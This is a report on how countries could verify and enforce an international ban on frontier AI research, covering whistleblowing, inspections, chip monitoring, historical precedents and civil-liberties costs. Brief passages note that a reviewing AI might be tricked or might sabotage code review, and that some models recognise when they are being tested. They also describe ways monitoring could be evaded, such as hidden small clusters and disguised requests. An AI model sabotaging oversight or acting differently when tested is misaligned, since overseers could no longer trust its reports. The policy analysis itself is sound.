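The Research Controls division, the international body that classifies research under the draft, would develop ways to check that countries were complying. Article IX suggests interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work, and placing American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. These would include former AI companies and projects that are hard to tell apart from restricted research.

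The domestic agency could deal with companies and individuals, but it would do little against a secret state project, because the same government would control both. To detect one, the agreement depends on foreign interviewers, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

Monitoring where people work has a precedent. In 1994, several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. Scher and colleagues think similar incentives could complement penalties, since the agreement might leave many AI researchers unemployed. A government that helped them find work would also have an ordinary reason to know where they were.

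### The 28 mechanisms

Scher sorts the mechanisms into four groups:

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants |
| Known high-risk organisations | 12 | Code review, resident auditors, review of research plans |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, monitoring inference |
| The spread of dangerous resources | 3 | Protecting existing algorithms, limiting access to AI that can do research |

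Five of the 28 mechanisms aren't verification in the usual sense. Teaching researchers the rules, for example, prevents violations but doesn't detect them. Scher ranks the mechanisms within each group by informally judging their benefits and drawbacks. Nobody has tried them against an actual AI research ban, so the ranking suggests which ones governments should develop first but doesn't measure how well each one works.

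### Finding a secret project

Whistleblowers can reveal things that sensors can't detect, such as a project's purpose. They could expose a state project or a company, but probably not someone working alone. The draft agreement would forbid retaliation, cancel any contract that stopped people from reporting, and require countries to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Governments could set up these protections quickly.

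The draft doesn't include cash rewards, because Scher and colleagues worry that they could look like paying citizens to betray their countries. Scher's later paper is more favourable. It cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A foreign government's secret project wouldn't pay a fine, so rewards for reporting one would need another source of funding.

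How well whistleblowing works depends mostly on the size of the project and the loyalty of its staff. If each of n people has a chance p of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| People who know about the project | If p is 0.1% | If p is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% |

The values of p are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones. A government would also choose people it trusted, and they wouldn't decide independently if they all believed the project was necessary. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the effectiveness of whistleblowing unclear for the same reason.

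Intelligence agencies already have the means to look for unusual hiring, payments, chip rentals and communications, which could reveal a state project, a company breaking the rules or a group of rogue researchers. Scher and colleagues expect a determined agency to notice a large effort with many researchers and chips. A few people exploring a new approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to find. If they published their results, inspectors could find them by reading the scientific literature, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear research.

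An intelligence agency may not want to reveal how it learned something, which makes its evidence hard for other countries to check. The draft partly avoids this problem by letting the United States and China each run an independent verification effort. Both countries would also receive everything the agreement's technical body collected.

Interviews could already be used to uncover gaps or contradictions in what researchers say about their work, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. But the draft would let a researcher's own government observe the interview to prevent misconduct. If that government were running a secret project, the researcher would have to expose it in front of the government's representatives. Barnett adds that interviews would be less useful if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate.

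Lie detectors alone couldn't verify a research ban. The CIA and the National Security Agency use polygraphs on all their staff, but scientists haven't established that the tests are reliable for screening. Suppose officials test 50,000 researchers, 200 of whom work on a secret project, and the test is wrong one time in ten. It would flag 180 of the guilty researchers and 4,980 innocent ones. Scher thinks weak evidence could still be a useful reason to investigate further, but officials would need other evidence to narrow down the list.

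Inspectors would eventually have to visit a site to confirm a suspicion. Under the draft, a country must give them access within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling for a challenge inspection, with a limit of 20 inspections per country per year. However, the United States or China could use its veto on the Council to block an inspection of its own secret project. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection, according to Scher, although nobody has ever called for one under it.

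A veto would at least look suspicious. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. But a government may have legitimate secrets at a military site, and Barnett notes that it would need to prove there was no AI project there even if none existed. He sees some hope in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

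### Checking known companies

Resident auditors would work full-time inside a company and watch its daily activity. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and governments could do something similar at AI companies without new technology. Auditors would be best at noticing an organised research programme using the company's own staff and computers. They could miss work done elsewhere, and they would need enough expertise to tell a prohibited improvement from routine maintenance.

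Automated code review could cover far more material. An AI system would read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only possible violations, so that foreign inspectors wouldn't see the company's secrets. Companies already use similar tools to find bugs. Before governments could rely on automated review, they would have to be able to prove that it had covered all the relevant code, that nobody could trick the reviewing AI, and that the AI wasn't sabotaging the process. Scher nevertheless thinks automated methods would be the best way to monitor known organisations.

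Simpler measures would mainly prevent accidental violations. Companies could register research plans in advance, which would help honest researchers avoid prohibited work. Several employees from different divisions could also sign regular statements that no such work was happening. The statements would cost very little, but Scher thinks they would be ineffective against a highly competent violator.

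The most useful check on approved training runs may be to review their code for unfamiliar methods, as inspectors would with the draft's whitelist. Someone who secretly developed a better algorithm might want to use it on a large declared cluster, where this review could expose it. Few other checks on declared chips could catch a secret project. Experts could probably start reviewing a small number of runs by hand, but automated review needs more development.

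The check can't reveal a method that people use only on hidden chips. It would also have trouble detecting improvements in training data. Scher notes that officials may find it hard even to define which data improvements are prohibited, and that methods for proving which data went into a model need further research.

Officials would test finished models to adjust the compute limits, and the results could also point to prohibited research at a company. Those results would justify only a closer look, because researchers can't yet reliably predict how capable a model should be, and some models recognise when they are being tested.

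### An invented case

Suppose a government secretly employs 200 researchers at a state institute with an undeclared data centre of 1,000 H100s. The data centre is about 60 times the size the draft allows without monitoring. If its chips ran at the speeds Scher and colleagues assume for sixteen chips, it could perform 10^24 operations in about 12 days.

| Mechanism | What it could reveal | How much depends on luck |
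|---|---|---|
| Employment records and interviews | Specialists whose jobs or accounts of their work don't add up | Less, if the institute recruited known researchers |
| Whistleblowers | The project and its purpose | A lot, since someone has to come forward |
| Intelligence gathering | Hiring, payments, purchases or messages | A lot, unless an agency already has a reason to look |
| Satellite images and power records | An unusual building or electricity supply | Almost entirely, at this size |
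| Review of declared training runs | A method developed at the institute | Works only if someone uses the method on declared chips |
| Resident auditors and code review | Nothing directly, because nobody has declared the institute | Not applicable |
| Challenge inspection | The data centre itself | Needs an earlier lead and the host government's consent |

The hardware would be hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the outward signs of data centres of different sizes. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks unusually large for the building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles what hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use. The paper cites a program that identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in a sample of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones.

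Purchase records might help, but they have gaps. Researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which is a thousand times what the institute would need. They acknowledge that their limit for reliable detection, 10,000 H100s, comes from a single open analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

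The institute's staff are therefore a better source of evidence than its building. If all 200 came from the leading companies, they would make up 4% of those companies' 5,000 technical staff, and Barnett thinks a government would find it hard to recruit top researchers without anyone noticing. If each staff member had a 0.1% chance of reporting the project each year, the chance that at least one did so within five years would be 63%. With 10 people, it would be only 5%. So with existing tools, other governments would have a reasonable chance of eventually discovering an institute of this size, but it might be years too late.

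### Why small clusters and automated researchers are the hardest problems

Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge. Researchers could use one to test ideas and to run AI systems that help with the research. Barnett's study of past innovations found that many algorithms took only a few chips to develop. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a cluster of 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and uses about as much electricity as a mid-sized business, of which there are millions. Better detection equipment might make such a cluster easier to find, but for now governments would have to find it mainly through the people who run it.

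AI systems that can do research would take away much of that evidence. Most AI research now needs both skilled people and computing power, but a sufficiently capable AI system would leave computing power as the only requirement. There would be no former colleagues to interview, and no researchers would have to leave their universities. Sixteen H100s could in theory produce five billion word-pieces a day, enough to run more than 1,100 copies of a 70-billion-parameter model at 50 word-pieces a second each. At a fifth of that output, they could still run over 200 copies, as many as the institute has researchers. Those chips would have no time left for experiments, and a model of that size may never be good enough to do the work. But if AI systems could do the research, the number of human researchers would no longer be a useful guide to the size of a project.

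To verify a research ban, governments would have to monitor inference, since AI systems could invent better algorithms without any new training. Inspectors would need to know what people asked models to do and what the models produced, including any code they ran.

Many AI companies already screen requests for prohibited uses, such as help with biological weapons. Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to add AI research to the list, but much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that the screening covered everything. Users might disguise their requests, and a lot of AI research looks like ordinary programming. The screening would also have to cover nearly every cluster that could run a model able to help with AI research. Barnett thinks governments would have to monitor even small clusters, and that containing such models could become prohibitively difficult.

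Governments could instead let chips run only approved models. The closest precedent Scher gives is copy-protection software for films and music, which has a poor record. Governments could also try to stop developers from building models that are good at AI research. One of his examples would limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and cap the model's score on tests of AI research. The limit on code would also make new models worse at ordinary programming, and no test can currently prove that a model lacks an ability.

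When AI systems do the research, monitoring their every action raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people that closely. This would help inspectors in declared data centres, but not in hidden ones.

### How far chip monitoring has developed

Several of these checks assume that inspectors can tell what a declared chip is doing. Two reviews of the technology agree that this is possible in principle but that most of the methods aren't ready. The earlier one, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that the vast majority would need years of research. Baker and colleagues, who reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts, describe six approaches:

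| Approach | What inspectors would examine | State of development in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | The chip's own record of its work | Some features are common, but serious security problems remain |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Engineers still have to develop suitable devices and ways to analyse the data |
| Sensors | Physical signs such as power use | Needs secure equipment and better methods for checking what owners declare |
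| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Ready |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Information that governments collect | Already in use |

Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified with the first three approaches, but they expect people to be able to get round these approaches until there is substantial progress. The earlier review is more optimistic about one device, a secure processor attached to existing chips, and estimates that engineers could design and test a version in less than two years.

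The two reviews differ more on which computers inspectors would need to monitor. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly because a narrower system gives governments less opportunity to abuse it. The earlier review warns that governments may have to monitor even relatively small data centres, since a developer could spread one training run across several of them. The lower limit suits a research ban better, because an important experiment may need far fewer than a thousand chips. A system that met every goal set by Baker and colleagues could still miss a lot of prohibited research.

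Progress since then has been mostly experimental. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. If the owner could later show that the declared work matched the fingerprints, inspectors would know that the chips had done nothing else. The method doesn't address undeclared data centres. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) discusses checking declarations against the electric current that chips draw. It cites recordings from Nvidia H200 chips, including some of training hidden within declared inference. Barnett wants governments to fund this kind of work because monitoring has to advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states.

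Even reliable monitoring of this kind might not be enough to enforce a research ban. A sensor that can distinguish training from inference is useful if all new training is illegal. But under the MIRI draft, some training would remain legal, and a prohibited experiment might look almost the same as a permitted one. Scher expects most realistic definitions of restricted research to be hard to enforce by classifying what chips are doing, so inspectors would probably need to see the code as well.

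If a halt began before the technology was ready, governments could rely on physical access. Inspectors could stay at data centres, install cameras and rerun some of the declared work. If this didn't provide enough assurance, the draft would require owners to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. This would work for any chip inspectors know about, but its owner could no longer use it for anything.

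Scher is unsure how easily countries could verify a research ban, and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism. He doesn't estimate how likely a secret project is to escape detection. Even without strong verification, a ban might stop most research, because most people and companies obey the law. The United States and China would each have to decide whether that was enough to justify restricting their own researchers.

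## What past restrictions on scientific knowledge achieved

Governments and scientists have tried to restrict dangerous knowledge before, either through secrecy, which hides results from other people while the work continues, or through prohibition, which stops the work. MIRI's draft agreement would rely mostly on prohibition, although it would also ban people from publishing the research.

| Case | What the restriction covered | Who imposed it | Period | Type |
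|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Design information | US government | Since 1946 | Secrecy |
| Cryptography | Research papers and exports | US government, partly through voluntary review | Late 1970s to 2000 | Secrecy |
| Recombinant DNA | Certain experiments | Scientists, then their funders | From 1974, looser after a few years | Prohibition |
| Bird flu | Two papers, then new funding | US government and researchers | 2011–12 and 2014–17 | Secrecy, then prohibition |
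| Soviet biological weapons | Development and production | International treaty | Since 1975 | Prohibition |

### Nuclear weapons design

In 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, tested how much protection secrecy gave. It asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a bomb using only public sources. A third joined a year later, and one of the first two then left. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to build a bomb.

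The National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the experiment, describes how it worked. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers but could communicate with the oversight committee only in writing, so that nobody would give away a secret through a facial expression. They chose a plutonium implosion bomb, partly because it was a more interesting problem than the simpler uranium design. By the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work, they had finished the design.

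It isn't clear that the physicists' bomb would have worked. James Frank, a senior weapons designer, told them afterwards that the explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. But Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, points out in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that two other Livermore scientists were less impressed. Their critique appears in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967). Livermore's own calculations disagreed with some of the physicists' figures, and the critics thought confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Censors have removed most of the details, but Wellerstein suspects a yield of a few kilotons at most.

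Even with a perfect design, a country would still have had to do most of the work. The experiment's report estimated that making the plutonium would require about $60 million for a reactor and processing plants, then about $10 million and several hundred staff each year to run them.

In an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (D'Agostino 2021), Wellerstein said that secrecy rarely explains which countries got the bomb. Politics, cost, treaties, allies and sabotage mattered more. Even the Soviet Union, which received American designs from the spy Klaus Fuchs, used them mainly to check its own work and decide what to aim for. Wellerstein accepted that secrecy may have added some delay, which could have given diplomats more time, but said this is hard to prove.

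The closest thing to plutonium in AI is a large supply of chips, so this history is a reason to control chips rather than hide ideas. The Livermore physicists thought their design was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. Developers of scale-dependent AI methods have a similar problem, but the comparison is weaker for early research because they can first try an idea on a small model. Bomb designers have no test that is nearly as cheap or easy to hide.

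People can also do more with written instructions alone in AI than in the fields restricted in the past. Wellerstein says instructions are rarely enough to build a complicated technology, because people need practical skill to follow them. He makes an exception for the code of a computer virus, which is already the finished product. Training code is somewhere between instructions and a finished product. Anyone with enough chips can run it, but keeping thousands of chips working together for months takes experience that engineers don't fully write down.

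Some of that experience could disappear during a long halt. In 1995, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi suggested that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons if people stopped designing them and the experts retired. In AI, losing that experience would make it harder to restart large training runs but would do less to stop someone using a method that works on a few chips.

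Secrecy officials also had trouble knowing what was already public. Wellerstein says people inside the system are bad at telling real secrets from information on Wikipedia. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021) reports that in 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist with little training in physics, pieced together the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and encyclopedia articles. Officials restricting AI research would face the same difficulty, since anyone can combine the thousands of papers already available.

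### Cryptography

Cryptography, the study of secret codes, is a closer comparison because a new code is an algorithm. It needs no rare material, and researchers can test many codes on ordinary computers. Until the 1970s, governments did most of the advanced work in secret. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, did this work in the United States.

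In 1973 and 1974, mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, invented public-key cryptography. It lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford worked out the idea independently and published it in 1976. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's history for the NSA's history centre, quotes an internal memo from that October concluding that the secret was out. GCHQ didn't admit to its earlier discovery until 1997.

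GCHQ gained little from its head start. Clifford Cocks, one of the inventors, says in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that the agency decided, correctly at the time, that his method was too expensive to use. So for a while the cost of computing limited the algorithm's use more than secrecy did.

An IBM team kept a different discovery secret for much longer. By 1974, while designing a code that became an American national standard, the team had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking codes by studying how small changes to a message affect its encrypted version. It made the code resistant to this attack and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the technique to itself, according to *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) by Coppersmith, a member of the team. Outsiders published the method only in 1990, about sixteen years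 later. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, by Biham and Shamir, who were among the rediscoverers, reports that soon afterwards the team admitted it had known about the method.

This is good evidence that people can keep an important algorithm secret for a long time. But very few people outside government were looking for it. A 1988 paper contained some of the ideas, and Biham and Shamir began their work that year. So once several capable people were studying the problem, the method became public within about two years.

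### How the NSA tried to control cryptography research

In 1977, an NSA employee wrote to the engineering society that had published Hellman's papers, warning that the society might be breaking arms export law. The employee gave only a home address, and the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, later said the employee had acted independently. Hellman was due to speak at a conference that October with two of his students. A university lawyer thought they could legally go ahead but told Hellman that Stanford couldn't go to jail for him, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014). Hellman presented the students' work himself, and nobody was prosecuted.

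Inman then sought a law like the one on atomic secrets to restrict cryptography research. According to an internal NSA history, the bill had no chance of passing because neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted such controls. The agency settled for voluntary review. Researchers would send it their papers when they submitted them to a journal, and it could ask for changes but not require them.

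By 1982, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both objections with the authors, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982). Wallerstein, a consultant to the US National Academies, warned that the same approach might not work in other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject well. The top AI conferences, by comparison, attract about 70,000 people. The NSA also worried that a major breakthrough could get out, since journals received the papers at the same time as it did. Inman recalled that the system lasted about a decade and then fell apart as people found more uses for cryptography.

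The NSA also reviewed applications for government grants, to try to influence research before it began. It approved one from Ron Rivest at MIT, who used the money to help develop RSA, a public-key system that became a foundation of internet security. According to the agency's internal history, the proposal was too general for reviewers to notice the threat. In 1980 the NSA objected to further proposals from Rivest and his colleague Leonard Adleman, but the National Science Foundation funded both. The draft agreement's Research Controls division would have to make similar predictions about AI projects, and the RSA grant is a reason to doubt that expert reviewers would reliably spot the important ones.

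The NSA had more success in slowing the adoption of encryption. It persuaded IBM to shorten the keys in the new national standard, which made the encryption easier for a powerful government to break. Companies usually followed the standard because other methods were harder to deploy. Inman later said that encryption spread more slowly than he had feared because there was little demand outside governments. Many people who used it made mistakes that helped eavesdroppers.

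Export controls had a similar effect on products. The United States treated commercial encryption as a munition until 1996, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) moved it to a less restrictive list. In January 2000, the government allowed companies to sell most encryption products abroad without a licence and relaxed the rules on publishing source code online. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000) cites the "marketplace realities" that American companies faced.

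In 2000, the U.S. Department of Commerce reported that the remaining controls on encryption exports could be very effective because few countries could make strong encryption. A year later, the department reported that the number of such countries was growing but still called the controls effective. Comparable foreign products were already easy to get, however, according to *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon*, an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale.

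The NSA couldn't prevent people from publishing new encryption algorithms, but standards, export rules and weak demand delayed their use. Similar delays might be less useful in AI, because one secret project could be enough to build a dangerous model, whereas encryption protects communications only when many people adopt it. Demand for better AI is also enormous. However, the NSA never had the power to ban the research, so its failure is better evidence about secrecy and voluntary restraint than about an enforced prohibition.

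### How long AI companies' secrets last

AI companies now keep many of their methods secret, mostly for commercial reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, training compute, data and training method out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months.

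The best-known case of a rival catching up involves reasoning models. OpenAI previewed its first, o1, in September 2024. It said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, but it didn't publish the details and hid the model's full reasoning from users. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which performed similarly on many tests, along with a paper explaining how to train it. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, said DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

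| Method | Known in secret | Published by others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption like RSA | 1973 | 1977 | About 4 years |
| Diffie and Hellman's method of exchanging keys | 1974 | 1976 | About 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years |
| Training reasoning models | By September 2024 | January 2025 | At least 4 months |

OpenAI must have had the method for some time before it announced o1, so its real lead was longer than four months. Knowing that the approach worked also helped DeepSeek, just as knowing that a bomb was possible helped the Livermore physicists. A laboratory that kept both the method and the model secret would have helped its rivals less.

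DeepSeek is a single case, so it can't show how long AI secrets usually last. Outsiders also learn only about the methods that rivals reproduce and publish. Employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs, which probably shortens many leads. None of this shows that a research ban would fail. DeepSeek caught up while it was free to do research, hire people and use thousands of chips, and a treaty would try to take those advantages away from everyone.

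### Recombinant DNA

In 1974, a group of prominent biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They worried about creating dangerous microbes by accident. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with safety precautions.

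Scher and colleagues cite the conference as evidence that scientists may voluntarily accept prohibitions when they aren't sure they can contain a new threat. The resulting guidelines banned some especially dangerous experiments, including copying toxin genes and genes from highly pathogenic organisms. The National Institutes of Health made its own version of the guidelines a condition of funding in 1976, then gradually relaxed them as the risks came to seem smaller. Nobody tried to keep the basic technique secret, and by 1978 scientists had used it to make human insulin in bacteria.

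Asilomar is the most encouraging of the five cases for supporters of research restrictions, but it was an easy one. The complete pause lasted only months and covered a small part of biology, and most laboratories depended on public funders who could enforce the later rules. The scientists also expected to resume their research. Biologists could study the risk through safer experiments in secure laboratories, whereas MIRI's researchers think the most serious dangers of AI may appear only in systems that nobody could safely test. An AI halt would therefore lack the steady supply of reassuring results that allowed biologists to relax their rules.

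### Bird flu research

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States altered H5N1, a deadly bird flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu affects ferrets much as it affects people. That December, an American advisory board asked the scientists and the journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

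This attempt at secrecy failed within months. Fouchier had already described the main result at a conference, and officials couldn't find a practical way to give the full details only to scientists and health agencies that needed them. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and both appeared in full by the end of June. Secrecy came too late because the teams had finished the experiments before it began.

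Stopping the work was more effective for a time. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to suspend this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the suspension lasted a year. In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a new system for reviewing proposals.

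The pause allowed exceptions and didn't bind laboratories with other sources of money. But it probably slowed the research, because governments pay for most of it and the work requires secure laboratories and trained staff. A similar cut in public funding would affect AI much less, since private companies pay for most frontier research. It might still affect universities, which could matter if a new approach to AI came from a few academics.

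### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest of these cases to a treaty that bans research. It came into force in 1975 and prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors and doesn't explicitly ban research. The Soviet Union, one of the three countries responsible for administering the treaty, secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people.

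Other governments had clues about the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected an accident at a weapons facility, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign investigators couldn't prove otherwise for years. The first senior scientist to reveal the programme, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

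The programme's size should have made whistleblowers likely. Suppose 10,000 of its staff understood its purpose, and each had a 0.1% chance of reporting it each year. Somebody would almost certainly have come forward in the first year. In reality, it took fourteen years for a well-placed scientist to do so, which suggests a much lower rate:

1 report / (10,000 people × 14 years) ≈ 0.0007% per person per year

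At that rate, the chance that any of a secret AI institute's 200 staff would report it within five years is about 0.7%, compared with 63% if each person had a 0.1% chance a year of doing so. The 0.7% rises to about 7% if only 1,000 people understood the Soviet programme. The rate is based on a single defector, which is very little evidence, and the Soviet Union made it unusually hard to leave the country or speak to foreigners. The draft agreement's protections for whistleblowers might also raise the rate. Still, the calculation is a reason not to rely on whistleblowers to expose a secret project in a closed country.

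The Soviet programme had laboratories, production plants and a test site, yet stayed hidden from most of the world. A secret project to improve algorithms would have much less to hide.

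## Enforcement tools and their cost to civil liberties

MIRI's draft agreement leaves each country to decide how to punish people who do prohibited research. Article IX requires only that the penalties be proportionate and severe enough to deter others. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin with funding and publication, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Governments also have harsher tools, which they already use in other fields:

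| Tool | Existing example | Whom it would reach | Main right at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing public funding | US ban on paying for some pathogen experiments | Universities and public laboratories | Usually none, since nobody has a right to a grant |
| Conditions on grants | Terms attached to most federal grants | Grant holders | Free speech, if the terms cover other work |
| Licences for researchers | British licences for animal experiments | Anyone working near the boundary of the ban | Freedom to choose one's work |
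| Review before publication | Agreements that CIA staff sign | Company staff, perhaps academics | Free speech |
| Secrecy orders | Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 | People applying for patents | Free speech and property |
| Export controls on teaching | US "deemed export" rule | Foreign students and colleagues, and their teachers | Free speech and equal treatment |
| Monitoring jobs and devices | Checks on staff with security clearances | Thousands of researchers or more | Privacy |
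| Prison | Atomic Energy Act | Anyone who breaks the ban | Personal liberty |

### Funding and licences

A government can usually decline to pay for research without violating anyone's rights. Since 1996, Congress has barred the federal health department from funding research that destroys human embryos, but scientists can still do this work with private money. A similar rule for AI would affect universities far more than companies.

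Conditions on grants can go further, within limits. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled that the government couldn't make groups adopt a policy opposing prostitution in return for money to fight AIDS. The government could decide what the money was for but not what the groups said outside the programme. A grant could therefore forbid restricted AI research within the funded project. A condition that stopped a university from using its own money to publish such research would be much harder to defend.

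Britain requires anyone who carries out regulated experiments on live animals to hold a personal licence, in addition to licences for the project and the site. Americans who work with the most dangerous pathogens need a security assessment by the FBI. Both systems control access to something physical. An AI licence required only for using large numbers of chips could do the same, but a licence required for any work on algorithms would apply to someone writing at home on a laptop.

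### Secrecy orders and review before publication

Under the Invention Secrecy Act, the US patent office must withhold a patent if the head of a government agency thinks that disclosing the invention would harm national security, as the Federal Register (2025) explains. The inventor then has to keep the invention secret and can go to prison for up to two years for disclosing it. FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table from the Federation of American Scientists, gives these official figures:

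| Fiscal year | New orders | New orders on private inventors | Orders lifted | In effect at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 40 | 6,471 |

The Navy and the Air Force requested most of the new orders in 2024. The video *Your patent sucks*, a less reliable source, lists 6,543 orders in effect for 2025 and 18 new ones on private inventors.

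Secrecy orders on patent applications are rare. The patent office received about 475,000 applications in fiscal 2025, 2% more than the year before (USPTO, 2026), so fewer than one application in 1,000 led to a new order in 2024. Most orders cover inventions the government helped develop (FAS, 2016), but in some years private inventors have received a large share of the new ones. They received 43 of the 85 new orders in 2018, and FAS (2018) calls such orders constitutionally suspect because they restrict a private person's speech in advance.

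Over the decades, agencies have used the Invention Secrecy Act to place hundreds of secrecy orders on cryptography patent applications, according to Scher and colleagues. But the Act would do little to enforce a ban on AI research, because agencies issue these orders only after someone applies for a patent, and AI researchers often publish without applying for one.

Review before publication would reach more of them. In the United States, such review mostly depends on consent. CIA employees agree to it when they take the job, and in 1980 the Supreme Court enforced the agreement against a former officer who had published a book without permission. An AI company could ask its staff to sign something similar, but an independent academic might refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that high-risk organisations submit the results of controlled research to officials,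 who could use automated screening to save time. It adds that computer scientists sometimes work semi-publicly, for instance in open code repositories. They would have to stop doing this for high-risk work, or the method would be public before anyone reviewed it.

Governments might also make researchers register their plans in advance, which raises the question of when the state can compel people to disclose information. Elon Musk's company xAI has raised this question in challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to disclose information about their training data. In March 2026, a judge refused to suspend the law but said xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. The case is on appeal. A requirement to register plans privately with a regulator might be easier to defend than a requirement to publish them.

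### Teaching as an export

The American deemed export rule treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign person as an export, even in a conversation inside the United States, so a company or university needs a licence first. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents, most university research that scientists intend to publish, or information that is already published, so a lecturer can explain the transformer architecture to anyone.

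The penalties can be serious. In 2009, a judge sentenced J. Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, to four years in prison under similar rules for military technology. Among other offences, Roth had let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work with restricted data from an Air Force drone project.

To use the deemed export rule for an AI research ban, the government would have to remove much of the exemption for university research. The burden would then fall mainly on foreign students and their teachers. Focusing on foreign students makes some sense if the aim is to stay ahead of China, but not if the United States and China have agreed that nobody should do the research, since an American student could also misuse a dangerous method. The draft agreement's ban on teaching prohibited research avoids this discrimination by applying to everyone, but it also restricts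 more speech.

### Monitoring and prison

Besides the interviews and auditors in MIRI's draft, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers monitoring software on work devices, secure workplaces where researchers can't bring their phones, and sting operations in which officials pose as recruiters for a secret project. Governments would monitor about 5,000 people if they included only the technical staff of leading companies, and 70,000 if they included everyone who attends the top AI conferences.

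In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, and officials usually need a warrant. Industries with a long history of close regulation are an exception, but in 2015 the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and vehicle scrapyards. Congress could try to add AI laboratories, but it would have a much weaker case for allowing warrantless searches of researchers' home computers.

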